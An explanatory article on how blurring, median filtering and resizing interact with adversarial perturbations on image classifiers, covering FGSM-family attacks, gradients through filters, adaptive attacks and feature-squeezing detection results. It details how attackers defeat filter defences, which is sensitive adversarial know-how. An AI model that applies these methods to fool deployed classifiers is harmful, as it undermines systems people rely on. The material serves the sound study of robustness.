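# Blurring and resizing in attacks on image classifiers and in defences against them

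## What do blurring and resizing do to an image and to an adversarial perturbation?

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "zebra" or "stop sign". An attacker can often cause a wrong label by adding a small, computed change to the pixels, too faint for a person to notice. That change is an adversarial perturbation, and the changed picture is an adversarial example. Researchers have proposed many defences since they first reported the problem in 2013. Two of the simplest are to blur the picture before classifying it, or to shrink it and enlarge it again, in the hope of removing the perturbation along with the fine detail. Attackers apply the same two operations to the perturbation, or to the calculation that produces it, which can make an attack succeed against classifiers they cannot inspect.

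Both uses turn on what exactly a blur removes from a grid of numbers, and a little arithmetic settles most of that.

### How an attacker computes a perturbation

A classifier turns an image x into a probability for each possible label. A loss function J(x, y) measures how badly those probabilities fit the true label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability on the true label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and 0.01 gives about 4.6. Training changes the network's weights to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise it.

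An attacker can choose the perturbation using the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, ∇ₓJ. For each pixel value, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases slightly. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 pixel values, and one backward pass through the network computes the gradient for all of them.

Without a limit on the perturbation, an attacker could replace the image with a different one. The perturbation budget ε sets that limit. Under the L∞ norm, the most common choice, ε is the most that any single pixel value can change. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and a budget of 16, often written 16/255, is customary in this literature.

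Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest way to spend that budget, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method changes every pixel value by ε, up where the loss gradient is positive and down where it is negative. Their explanation starts from a linear model, which multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m, the perturbation shifts the sum by εmn, so the shift grows with the number of pixels even when ε stays fixed. In an invented example with 268,203 values and weights of average size 0.01, changing each value by 1/255, the smallest step an 8-bit image can hold, shifts the sum by about 10.5. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave linearly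 enough for the same effect to occur.

A network is not exactly linear, though, so the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to what happens a full ε away. The iterative version, I-FGSM, therefore takes T small steps of size α = ε/T and recomputes the gradient after each one. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added a running memory of past gradients. This is MI-FGSM:

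$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The attack starts from g₀ = 0 and the clean image. The decay factor μ sets how much of the old direction carries over, and setting μ = 0 gives I-FGSM. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values) puts gradients from different steps on the same scale, since their raw sizes vary a good deal. The method uses momentum because plain iteration tends to overfit, finding a perturbation that exploits quirks of one network and fails on others. When Dong and colleagues computed perturbations on the network Inception v3 and tested them on Inception v4, I-FGSM fooled Inception v4 on 22.8% of images, single-step FGSM on 28.2% and MI-FGSM on 48.8%.

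All of this describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong label, which is much harder when there are a thousand possible labels. The attacker replaces the true label in J with the chosen one and steps down the gradient, so the plus sign before α becomes a minus.

### What the attacker knows

The attacker computes the perturbation on a source model and aims it at a target model. How far the two differ depends on access:

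- In a white-box attack they are the same. The attacker has the whole target, including any defence in front of it, and can take gradients through everything.
- In a grey-box attack the attacker has the classifier but computes the perturbation without the preprocessing step that the defender has placed before it. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, use the term in this sense.
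- In a transfer attack the attacker has only some other network, computes the perturbation there, and hopes that it also works on the target.
- In a query attack the attacker can submit images to the target and read the answers. The answers may include scores for each label or only the winning label, which makes the job harder.

Papers use "black box" for both transfer attacks and query attacks. Sharma and colleagues use it for the first, whereas Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, use it mostly for the second, so numbers from the two papers are not directly comparable.

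For a blurring defence, the most important difference in attacker access is between grey-box and white-box. Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction*, describe it as the difference between defence-unaware and defence-aware attackers. A defence-unaware attacker knows the classifier thoroughly but doesn't know that its input is filtered first. A defence-aware attacker also knows about the filter and designs an adaptive attack around it. A defence that works only against unaware attackers depends on the filter staying secret.

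The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacked images on which the attack achieves its goal. Defenders more often report clean accuracy, the share of images the classifier gets right with no attack, and robust accuracy, the share it gets right under a stated attack. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of more than a hundred transfer attacks, uses what have become the standard settings of ε = 16/255 and ten steps of 1.6/255 for untargeted attacks, with 300 steps for targeted ones.

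### The filters

A blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbourhood. The mean filter, or box filter, gives every pixel in the window the same weight. The Gaussian filter gives the centre pixel the most weight and other pixels less as their distance increases, in proportion to exp(−(n² + m²)/2σ²) for a neighbour n columns and m rows away. The standard deviation σ sets the width of the blur. In practice the window stops at about three standard deviations, so a Gaussian with σ = 2 covers a patch roughly 13 pixels across. The weights in both filters should add up to 1 to preserve the image's overall brightness.

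A median filter sorts the values in the window around each pixel and takes the middle one. It removes a single wrong pixel among equal neighbours, whereas a mean filter spreads the error over the whole window. Median filters also keep edges sharper.

The mean and Gaussian filters are linear, and the median filter is not. For a linear filter F, an image x and a perturbation δ,

$$F(x + \delta) = F(x) + F(\delta)$$

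Apart from rounding, a linear blur changes the perturbation δ in the same way for every image, so we can study its effect on δ alone.

The effect of a median filter on a perturbation depends on the underlying image, and no general formula covers it. If a perturbation that alternates between +2 and −2 is added to a flat row of pixels with value 100, the row becomes 102, 98, 102, 98. A three-pixel median then turns each 98 into 102, because both its neighbours are 102, and turns each 102 into 98 in the same way. The perturbation keeps its full strength, but its signs flip. If the same perturbation is added to a slope of 10, 20, 30, 40, the row becomes 12, 18, 32, 38. These values are still in rising order, so each pixel is already the median of its window and the filter changes nothing.

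### Spatial frequency

A general formula for linear filters uses spatial frequency, which is how quickly values change across the image. Broad shading has a low frequency and fine texture has a high one. *Frequency-Domain Membership Inference Does Not Beat Confidence Thresholding* (Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki, 2026) counts frequency in cycles per image. In these units, zero is a uniform grey. The upper limit, called the Nyquist limit, is half the image width in pixels, because the fastest possible change is up on one pixel and down on the next.

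Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the discrete cosine transform (DCT) works out how much of each wave the image contains. For a square image X with d pixels a side, the version that Guo and colleagues use comes to

$$V(j,k) = c_j\, c_k \sum_{m=0}^{d-1} \cos\frac{\pi(2m+1)j}{2d} \sum_{n=0}^{d-1} \cos\frac{\pi(2n+1)k}{2d}\; X(m,n)$$

The transform multiplies the image by a wave pattern, pixel by pixel, and adds up the products. A large total means that the image contains a lot of that pattern. The indices j and k count half-cycles down and across, so small indices stand for long waves. The factors c only set the scale. An inverse transform rebuilds the image exactly from its coefficients V.

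The transform also works on a perturbation, because a perturbation is a grid of numbers too. Setting every coefficient above some index to zero and transforming back gives a blunt low-pass filter (a filter that keeps low frequencies and weakens high ones). Sharma and colleagues do this to perturbations on images 299 pixels wide. Keeping the lowest 128 indices in each direction retains 18.3% of the coefficients and discards every wave shorter than about 4.7 pixels.

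Most of a photograph's recognisable content is in its low frequencies, so JPEG compression, which relies on the DCT, can discard much of the fine detail without viewers noticing. Perturbations from an unrestricted attack tend to be high-frequency. Guo and colleagues describe them as almost exclusively so, with small changes to single pixels scattered over the image. If both patterns always held, blurring, which removes high frequencies, would be close to an ideal defence. Liang and colleagues reason this way when they treat the perturbation as additive noise, and they show a photograph of a zebra that the network GoogLeNet still labels correctly after blurring or resizing.

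### One small blur, worked through

Take the blur with weights [1/4, 1/2, 1/4] on a single row of pixels. Each new value is half the old one plus a quarter of each neighbour. Feed it a wave cos(ωn), where n is the pixel's position and ω = 2π divided by the wavelength in pixels. The output is

$$\tfrac14\cos(\omega(n-1)) + \tfrac12\cos(\omega n) + \tfrac14\cos(\omega(n+1)) = \left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cos\omega\right)\cos(\omega n)$$

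because the two outer cosines add up to 2 cos ω cos(ωn), weighted by a quarter. The same wave comes out, multiplied by 1/2 + 1/2 cos ω. That multiplier is the filter's frequency response. MIT's *Blur Filters*, a textbook chapter, gives it as 2 + 2 cos ω for the weights [1, 2, 1], which is the same thing before dividing by 4.

This blur can affect two perturbations with the same budget very differently. Suppose the first alternates +ε, −ε, +ε, −ε. Its wavelength is two pixels, so ω = π, cos ω = −1 and the response is zero. The blur erases it because, at a pixel with +ε, half of +ε plus two quarters of −ε is zero. If the second is a wave eight pixels long, ω = π/4 and the response is 0.854, so the blur leaves about 85% of it. An attacker with a budget of 16 would lose all 16 in the first case and a little over 2 in the second.

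Other filters have other responses. The table gives the percentage of a wave's height that three of them leave, computed from their formulas:

| Wavelength in pixels | [1/4, 1/2, 1/4] | Mean of 3 pixels | Gaussian, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −33 | 0 |
| 3 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 50 | 33 | 1 |
| 8 | 85 | 80 | 29 |
| 16 | 96 | 95 | 73 |
| 32 | 99 | 99 | 93 |

The −33 is negative because a three-pixel mean reverses the signs of the alternating perturbation as well as shrinking it to a third of its height. Yet the same mean completely removes the slower three-pixel wave. MIT lists this among the reasons to prefer Gaussian-like weights, whose response falls steadily as frequency rises.

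Blurring an image along both axes multiplies a wave's height by the product of the blur's responses along the two axes. The small blur, applied this way, removes a checkerboard of +ε and −ε, and a wave eight pixels long in each direction keeps 73% of its height.

A blur, then, removes only what is fine-grained, and its width decides what counts as fine. A defender can always reach for a wider one. With σ = 2 the eight-pixel wave drops to 29%. But the filter multiplies the image's own eight-pixel waves by the same 0.29, and the classifier may need those. The L∞ budget, meanwhile, puts no restriction on frequency at all. A checkerboard of ±ε and a uniform brightening by ε cost the attacker exactly the same, and no blur whose weights add up to 1 touches the second one, edges of the picture aside. (The two are not equally hard to spot. Sharma and colleagues found low-frequency perturbations visible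 at 16/255.)

The sign function in FGSM turns every value into +ε or −ε, so a slow wave becomes a row of flat blocks whose abrupt edges contain high frequencies. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) points out that L∞ perturbations built this way therefore do not stay strictly inside a chosen low-frequency band. Blurring removes only part of such a perturbation. If four pixels of +ε alternate with four of −ε, for example, the small blur leaves the two inner pixels of each block at the full ±ε and reduces the two at the edges to half.

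### Shrinking and enlarging

Resizing also discards detail. The crudest way to shrink an image by a factor D is to keep only every D-th pixel in each direction. *ECE 417 Lecture 24* (Hasegawa-Johnson, 2017) writes this as y[m, n] = x[mD, nD]. To return the image to its old size, the program has to estimate the missing pixels. Bilinear interpolation does this by taking a weighted average of the nearest pixels, with more weight on closer ones. In a one-dimensional example from *Resampling*, a book chapter on resizing from MIT CSAIL, the value at position 1.3 is 0.7 times pixel 1 plus 0.3 times pixel 2. In two dimensions, the method averages along the rows and then between them, so four pixels contribute.

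Downsampling and upsampling are both linear, so applying one after the other also acts on the perturbation separately from the image. Unlike a blur, this combination does not treat every position alike, and it can turn the finest possible perturbation into the coarsest without weakening it. For example, if downsampling keeps every second pixel, the alternating perturbation +ε, −ε, +ε, −ε, … becomes +ε, +ε, …, which upsampling enlarges into a uniform brightening by ε. If the sampling starts one pixel later, the result is a uniform darkening.

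This is aliasing, in which fine detail reappears as false coarse detail. It happens at other wavelengths too. For example, a three-pixel wave that is shrunk by two and enlarged again comes back as a six-pixel wave. When a program keeps one sample in every D, D different frequencies in the original row land on each frequency in the shrunken one, as the formula in the University of Illinois' *ECE 417 Lecture 7* shows, and no later processing can separate them. To avoid aliasing, the sampling rate along each axis must be more than twice the highest frequency present, according to lecture slides from the University of Rochester.

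Blurring an image before shrinking it prevents aliasing. A blur with weights [1/4, 1/2, 1/4] reduces the alternating perturbation to zero, so it cannot alias when the image is shrunk. MIT CSAIL treats this prefilter as part of any proper resize, and as the dominant part when an image gets smaller.

Plain bilinear shrinking has no such prefilter. It reads only the four pixels nearest to each sampling point, so when shrinking by a factor of eight it ignores most of the image. Whether a resize removes a perturbation can also depend on where the program places its sampling points. If they fall midway between two pixels, shrinking by a factor of two averages each +ε with a −ε and the alternating perturbation cancels. If they fall on the pixels, the perturbation aliases instead. Two defences that resize the input may therefore affect the same perturbation differently.

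### Randomized smoothing is a different operation

One well-known defence has "smoothing" in its name and blurs nothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take a classifier f, add random Gaussian noise to the image many times over, classify every noisy copy, and return the label that comes up most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P(f(x + z) = c), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

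The averaging here is a majority vote over the classifier's predictions for noisy copies of the image. It does not mix neighbouring pixels, and each noisy copy has more high-frequency content than the original. The σ in this formula is the strength of the noise, not the width of a blur.

In return, the method gives a guarantee that a spatial blur lacks. If the top label has probability p_A under the noise and the runner-up has probability p_B, a perturbation cannot change the answer when its L2 norm (the square root of the summed squares) is below (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. This limit is 0.64 for σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9, p_B = 0.1 and pixel values from 0 to 1. Cohen and colleagues note that a perturbation with norm 1 can change a thousand pixels by 8 levels out of 255 each. The guarantee holds for perturbations of any frequency.

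Attacks, like defences, use two kinds of averaging that are easy to confuse. One averages the gradients computed on many noisy copies of an image. The other, gradient blurring, averages each entry of a single gradient with the entries next to it.

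## Why can the same filter serve both the defender and the attacker?

During a white-box attack on a classifier with a blur in front of it, the image passes through the blur on the way in, and the gradient passes back through it on the way to the pixels. For most blurs, the backward pass applies the same blur to the gradient, so a defender who smooths the image also smooths the attacker's gradient. If there is no filter, an attacker can get a similar gradient by smoothing it themselves.

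### The gradient through a filter

Write the image x as one long column of pixel values. A linear filter is then a matrix A, whose entry in row i and column j is the weight of input pixel j in output pixel i. The classifier receives Ax. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to what the classifier receives, computed at Ax. A small perturbation δ changes the classifier's input by Aδ, so the loss changes by about

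$$g \cdot (A\delta) = (A^{\top} g) \cdot \delta$$

The right-hand side is only a rearrangement, in which Aᵀ is the transpose of A (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped). But it shows the gradient with respect to the pixels that the attacker controls:

$$\nabla_x \left[ J(Ax, y) \right] = A^{\top} \, (\nabla J)(Ax, y)$$

This is the chain rule, which Guesmi and Shafique (2025) state in *DRIFT* for any differentiable filter, with the matrix of the filter's derivatives in place of A. Attackers need no special software for it, because the convolution layers inside a network are matrices too. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) describes the backward pass through such a layer as multiplication by the transpose. An attacker who knows the defender's blur adds it to the network as an extra first layer and runs the usual attack.

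The transpose of a convolution is another convolution with the kernel mirrored (*Self Normalizing Flows*, 2020). If a filter averages each pixel with its left neighbour, its transpose averages each gradient entry with its right neighbour. If the kernel is symmetric, like [1/4, 1/2, 1/4] or any Gaussian, then Aᵀ = A, and the attacker's gradient is an ordinary gradient computed at the blurred image and then blurred with the defender's kernel.

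The way a program handles the borders can make A slightly asymmetric. If it fills in the missing pixel beyond the edge by reflecting the row about its end pixel, the second pixel has weight 1/2 in the first output, but the first pixel has weight 1/4 in the second.

### The gradient through a resize

Shrinking an image with a matrix D and then enlarging it with a matrix U applies A = UD, whose transpose is Aᵀ = DᵀUᵀ. Backpropagation therefore multiplies the gradient first by Uᵀ, which shrinks it, and then by Dᵀ, which returns it to full size. The gradient is also downsampled and then upsampled, though not always by the same operations as the image.

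Shrinking an image with D and enlarging it again with U applies the same filter to the image and to the gradient if D averages each block of pixels and U copies each average back across its block. *A Priori Generalizability Estimate for a CNN* (2025) notes that summing over a block and copying across a block are each other's transposes. Averaging is summing with a constant factor, and the factors cancel when UD is transposed, so UD is symmetric. Halving an image by bilinear interpolation can also amount to averaging blocks of two by two, according to *What it Thinks is Important is Important* (2019). But if U then enlarges the result bilinearly, UD is no longer symmetric, and the image comes out smooth while the gradient comes out in blocks.

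A resize that skips pixels behaves quite differently. Take four pixels in a row, keep pixels 1 and 3, and copy each across two places. The classifier receives (x₁, x₁, x₃, x₃), and the attacker's gradient is

$$A^{\top} g = (g_1 + g_2,\; 0,\; g_3 + g_4,\; 0)$$

This gradient is zero at the pixels the filter ignores and unusually large at the others, because each of those others feeds two of the classifier's inputs. By the rule in *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020), plain bilinear shrinking by a factor of eight in each direction uses only four of every 64 pixels, so the other 60 have a gradient of exactly zero. An attacker who applied the same resizing code to an ordinary gradient would instead get (g₁, g₁, g₃, g₃), which is blocky and has lost g₂ and g₄.

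### On the input, the gradient or the perturbation

The defender can only filter the input, including any perturbation the attacker has added. The attacker can filter the gradient before taking its sign, or filter the perturbation itself. The gradient in the table is from the attack's first step, when the perturbation is still zero.

| Filter acts on | The classifier receives | The attacker's gradient |
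|---|---|---|
| Input | Ax + Aδ | Aᵀ∇J(Ax) |
| Gradient | x + ε · sign(A∇J(x)) | A∇J(x) |
| Perturbation | x + Aδ | Aᵀ∇J(x) |

Whether the defender filters the input or the attacker filters the perturbation, the classifier receives the filtered perturbation Aδ. The only difference is that filtering the input also blurs the underlying image, so the defender loses image detail and the attacker does not.

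With a symmetric filter, the two attacking versions start from the same gradient but differ in when they apply the sign function. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (Dong, Pang and colleagues, 2019) introduced attacks that blur the gradient and then take its sign. Every pixel where the blurred gradient is non-zero therefore changes by the full ε, but the perturbation has some hard edges. In their frequency-masking experiments, Sharma and colleagues instead filter the perturbation after any sign step, which makes it smooth. But averaging values between −ε and +ε usually gives a value smaller than ε in magnitude, so part of the budget goes unused unless the attacker scales the perturbation up again.

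*Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations* (Shaham, Garritano and colleagues, 2018) tests two attacks that each use only part of the exact gradient through a filter A, which is Aᵀ∇J(Ax). The filtered gradient attack takes the gradient at the unfiltered image and smooths it. The paper derives this attack by writing the image as a sum of waves and letting the attacker change only the waves that the defence retains. The other attack, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), comes from Anish Athalye and colleagues. It runs the image through the filter but ignores the filter when computing the gradient, which gives ∇J(Ax) without the Aᵀ. This is sensible for a step like JPEG compression, whose rounding has no useful derivative. For a blur, the exact gradient takes just one more convolution to compute, so a blur defence tested only against BPDA has not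 been tested against the strongest attack.

### Why the median filter does not fit

No fixed matrix A describes a median filter, because the pixel it selects depends on the image. The filter still has a derivative at nearly every image. Each output pixel is a copy of one input pixel, so the backward pass sends the output pixel's whole gradient entry to that input pixel. In a window with values 10, 50 and 20, the median is 20, so the gradient entry for the centre pixel goes to its right-hand neighbour. Where pixel values rise or fall steadily, the filter leaves them unchanged, and the gradient also passes back unchanged.

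Running a median filter over the gradient therefore differs from differentiating through one. Filtering the gradient would delete a single large entry surrounded by zeros, whereas the true backward pass would keep it and perhaps move it. Filtering the perturbation δ alone also doesn't show what the filter will do to x + δ. These differences don't protect the defender, however. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) built a median filter into the model under attack and still fooled it on every image they tried, with perturbations no larger than those needed without the filter.

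### A four-pixel example

Consider a linear classifier that sees four pixels and computes the score w · x with weights w = (3, −1, 1, −3). A positive score gives the right label, so the attacker wants to push the score down, and "damage" here means how far it falls. To avoid edge effects, let the pixels form a ring in which pixel 4 is next to pixel 1. Applying the blur [1/4, 1/2, 1/4] to the weights gives

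$$Aw = (0.5,\; 0.5,\; -0.5,\; -0.5)$$

The first entry, for example, is half of 3 plus a quarter each of −1 and −3. Since w · (Ax) = (Aw) · x for a symmetric blur, putting the blur in front of the classifier gives another linear classifier, with weights Aw.

The weights w are the sum of a coarse pattern, (1, 1, −1, −1), and twice a fine one, (1, −1, 1, −1). This blur halves the amplitude of the coarse pattern, a wave four pixels long, and erases the fine one, which is the alternating wave.

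An attacker with a budget of ε subtracts ε times the signs of the weights they are targeting. These signs are (1, −1, 1, −1) for w and (1, 1, −1, −1) for Aw.

| Attacker subtracts | Damage to the plain classifier | Damage to the blurred classifier |
|---|---|---|
| ε · sign(w) | 8ε | 0 |
| ε · sign(Aw) | 4ε | 2ε |

The attack that ignores the blur is the best possible one against the plain classifier but useless against the blurred one. A defender who tested only that attack would conclude that the blur had solved the problem. Blurring the weights first halves the damage to the plain classifier, but the attack now works on both. BPDA would fail completely here because it leaves the blur out of the backward pass and so produces the first attack, sign(w).

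Filtering the perturbation instead turns ε · sign(Aw) into a pattern of height ε/2, which does 2ε of damage to the plain classifier and ε to the blurred one. Doubling the pattern to reach the allowed height of ε gives the same step as blurring the gradient.

The zero in the table is largely due to the sign function. Guesmi and Shafique argue that an attack transfers between two filtered pipelines to the extent that their gradients align, and they measure that alignment by the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients. For w and Aw this is 0.2, so a step along w itself would do some damage to the blurred classifier. Taking the sign makes the entries of size 1 as large as those of size 3, which leaves only the fine pattern.

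*Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) works out the general version. Its defence splits an image into wavelets, which are short, localised waves, and keeps only the few with the largest coefficients. If P is the matrix that does this for a given image, the greatest damage without a defence is ε‖w‖₁, the budget times the sum of the absolute weights. An attacker who ignores the defence does ε|sign(w) · Pw| of damage, and an informed one does ε‖Pw‖₁. In *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues, 2018), a linear classifier of handwritten digits fell to 0.25% accuracy under attack with no defence. Keeping 2% of the coefficients raised that to 98.37% against the uninformed attack and 95.37% against the informed one. The informed attacker gains much less here than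 in the four-pixel example because digits are simple shapes that a few wavelets describe well, so the defence can discard nearly everything else without losing the digit.

### When the filtered attack fails on the unfiltered model

An attack computed through a blur can fail on a real network when the blur is removed, although the four-pixel example makes sign(Aw) look like a safe choice for an attacker who isn't sure whether the target uses one. Addad, Kodjabachian and Meyer (2018), in *Clipping Free Attacks Against Artificial Neural Networks*, put a 3 by 3 pixel mean filter in front of Inception v3 and ran a targeted attack through it with a budget of 4 out of 255. The attack succeeded on 95.4% of images, but the success rate dropped to 3.2% when they removed the filter and classified the same adversarial examples.

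Part of the reason may be that a three-pixel mean reverses the alternating wave instead of erasing it. If a classifier on the ring has the weights (1, −1, 1, −1), the mean multiplies them by −1/3. The informed attacker's step then lowers the filtered classifier's score by 4ε/3 but raises the plain classifier's score by 4ε. A filter whose frequency response is never negative, such as [1/4, 1/2, 1/4], avoids this as long as the attacker steps along the blurred gradient itself. Taking the sign of that gradient removes the guarantee, because it can bring back fine detail that the blur had removed.

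Addad and colleagues avoided this problem by adding the losses of the filtered and unfiltered networks and attacking the sum. The attack's success rate rose to 99.9% without the filter and 98.4% with it. An equal sum would not have helped on the four-pixel classifier, because w + Aw has the same signs as w, so the damage is still 8ε without the blur and 0 with it. The attacker has to give the blurred classifier more than twice the weight of the unblurred one before the signs switch to those of Aw. An equal sum works better on a network attacked repeatedly, probably because a network's loss flattens out once the attack on it has succeeded, and the other network's gradient then dominates the sum.

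### What the defender gives up

The blur reduces the damage from the attack, but it also changes the clean image's score, called the margin. The attacker succeeds when the damage exceeds the margin, so the defender has to account for both.

The image c(1, 1, −1, −1), where c is a positive number setting the contrast, has a margin of 4c on the plain classifier and 2c on the blurred one. The plain classifier fails when 8ε reaches 4c, so it tolerates a budget of c/2. The blurred classifier, facing the informed attack, fails when 2ε reaches 2c, so it tolerates a budget of c. The tolerable budget doubles because the blur reduces the margin to a half but the attack's damage to a quarter.

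For the image c(1, −1, 1, −1), the plain classifier has a margin of 8c and tolerates an attack budget of c. Blurring sets every pixel to zero, which removes the margin, so the classifier cannot recognise the image even without an attack.

Most images contain both patterns. For c(1, 1, −1, −1) + d(1, −1, 1, −1), the plain classifier tolerates c/2 + d and the blurred one tolerates c, so the blur helps only if d is less than half of c. For any linear classifier and any symmetric blur that leaves both scores positive, the condition is

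$$\frac{w \cdot Ax}{w \cdot x} \;>\; \frac{\|Aw\|_1}{\|w\|_1}$$

The left side is the share of the margin that remains after the blur, and the right side is the share of the worst-case damage that remains. Multiplying all the weights by a constant changes neither side, so a defender can't recover the lost margin by scaling up the scores. Blurring helps when the classifier relies on fine detail that is barely needed to classify the images, but hurts when that detail distinguishes the labels.

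Real classifiers lose accuracy this way. Shaham and colleagues put a low-pass filter in front of Inception v3 without retraining it, and its accuracy on clean images dropped from 95.6% to 85.5%. Inception v4's accuracy dropped from 96.7% to 89%.

An attacker who blurs a perturbation has to make it larger. *SmoothFool* (Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues, 2019) derives a smooth perturbation that just flips a linear classifier's decision, by moving the image along the blurred weights until the score reaches zero. The closer the blurred weights are to being at right angles to the original ones, the larger the perturbation has to be, and at exactly right angles the method fails. On the four-pixel classifier, the perturbation along the blurred weights Aw needs an L2 norm about 2.2 times that of the one along w. Dabouei and colleagues report that the gradients of real networks contain so much fine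 detail that the smooth step often takes pixels outside their valid range. Clipping each pixel separately would make the perturbation rough, so they spread each correction over the neighbouring pixels.

Blurring helps the attacker when the source model's gradient is dominated by fine detail that does not affect the target, either because the target blurs its input or because its training has made it insensitive to such detail. If the target responds to the same fine detail as the source, blurring weakens the attack, as in the drop from 8ε to 4ε.

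### How far the linear picture goes

A network's gradient changes from one image to the next, whereas a linear classifier's weights w do not. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues describe networks as "locally linear". Many networks are built from units that either pass a signal on or block it, and as long as no unit switches between the two, the network is exactly a linear classifier with weights that depend on the image. A small perturbation switches few units, but a large one may switch many, and the damage then has a second part that the linear formula leaves out. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues point out that an attacker may sometimes do better by using the whole perturbation budget in one step, to switch as many units as possible, than by taking small steps that follow the linear formula.

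Blurring the input can also change which units in the network are active, even before an attack begins. The exact gradient through the defender's filter uses ∇J(Ax), while an attacker who blurs the gradient of an unfiltered source model uses ∇J(x). These are identical for a linear classifier but can differ for a network, and more so as the blur gets wider. Blurring the gradient therefore only approximates an attack through the defender's filter.

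A filter that adapts to the image gives the attacker another source of error. Marzi and colleagues found that when their defence kept a larger share of the wavelet coefficients, the informed attack did less damage than the uninformed one. The perturbation had changed which coefficients were among the largest, so the attacker had optimised against a matrix P that no longer applied. They note that an attack that recomputed P as it went along would do better.

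## Does blurring the input protect a classifier?

A small blur or median filter undoes many adversarial perturbations, but few of those computed by an attacker who took the filter into account. Most of the evidence dates from 2017, when several groups proposed filters as defences and others broke them. The few tests from 2025 and 2026 agree with the earlier results, though they leave some gaps.

### Feature squeezing

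The best-known filtering defence uses the filter to detect attacks. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) run the classifier on the input image and on one or more simplified copies. The system rejects the image as adversarial if the predictions differ a lot, and otherwise accepts it. The reasoning is that a mild filter should barely change the prediction for an unaltered photograph, but may remove an adversarial perturbation and restore the original label.

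Xu and colleagues test three kinds of simplifying steps, which they call squeezers. The first rounds the colours to fewer bits. The second is a median filter with a window of two by two or three by three pixels. The third, non-local means, replaces each patch with an average of similar-looking patches from a wider area.

If g(x) is the classifier's list of probabilities for image x, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the squeezers, the detector computes

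$$\text{score}(x) = \max_i \; \| g(x) - g(s_i(x)) \|_1$$

The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of probabilities, using the largest sum that any squeezer produces. It ranges from 0, when the predictions are identical, to 2, when each prediction gives all its probability to a different label. With only two labels, a prediction of 0.9 and 0.1 that becomes 0.2 and 0.8 after filtering scores 1.4. The defender sets the threshold so that no more than 5% of clean images exceed it, which requires no examples of attacks.

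Xu and colleagues tested the detector with up to eleven attacks on the datasets MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 pixels wide), CIFAR-10 (colour images of ten kinds of object, 32 pixels wide) and ImageNet (photographs in a thousand categories). None of the attacks took the squeezers into account.

| Dataset | Squeezers | Successful attacks detected | Clean images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit colour, 2×2 median | 98.15% | 3.98% |
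| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit colour, 2×2 median, non-local means | 84.53% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet | 5-bit colour, 2×2 median, non-local means | 85.94% | 8.33% |

On the two colour datasets, the median filter accounted for most of the detection. The 2×2 median alone detected 83.6% of the successful attacks on CIFAR-10 and 81.6% on ImageNet.

The combined detector did much worse than average on some attacks. On CIFAR-10 it caught only 20.8% of successful FGSM examples and 55% of those from FGSM's iterated version, although both were among the earlier attacks tested. Xu and colleagues suspect that the filters cannot remove these attacks' perturbations because they are larger than those of more advanced attacks. That explanation fits FGSM but not the iterated version. On CIFAR-10 the iterated version's perturbations were smaller than those of an L∞ attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which the detector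 caught at least 98% of the time.

Whether an attack is targeted may matter more. On both colour datasets, the three untargeted attacks were the hardest to detect. A slight change to the image may be enough to stop a targeted attack from producing its one chosen label, whereas an untargeted attack still succeeds if the filtered copy gets any wrong label.

False alarms are also a bigger problem than their rate suggests, because most images that a deployed classifier receives are clean. If 10 images in 10,000 were adversarial, the detector would catch about 8 of them and reject about 490 clean images at the CIFAR-10 rates. A stricter threshold reduces the false alarms but misses more attacks. Xu and colleagues cut the false alarm rate on CIFAR-10 to 1.28% to compare their detector with a rival, and at that rate it caught 61.88% of the successful attacks.

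### What the filter costs on clean images

A defender could also skip the comparison and just classify the filtered image. Xu and colleagues advise against this because an attacker can exploit a single known squeezer, but they did measure how well it works. The accuracy under attack in this table is an average over all the attacks, on images that the classifier got right before they were attacked.

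| Dataset and filter | Accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no filter | 13.00% | 99.43% |
| MNIST, 2×2 median | 48.10% | 99.28% |
| MNIST, 3×3 median | 55.30% | 98.95% |
| CIFAR-10, no filter | 2.27% | 94.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 2×2 median | 77.27% | 89.29% |
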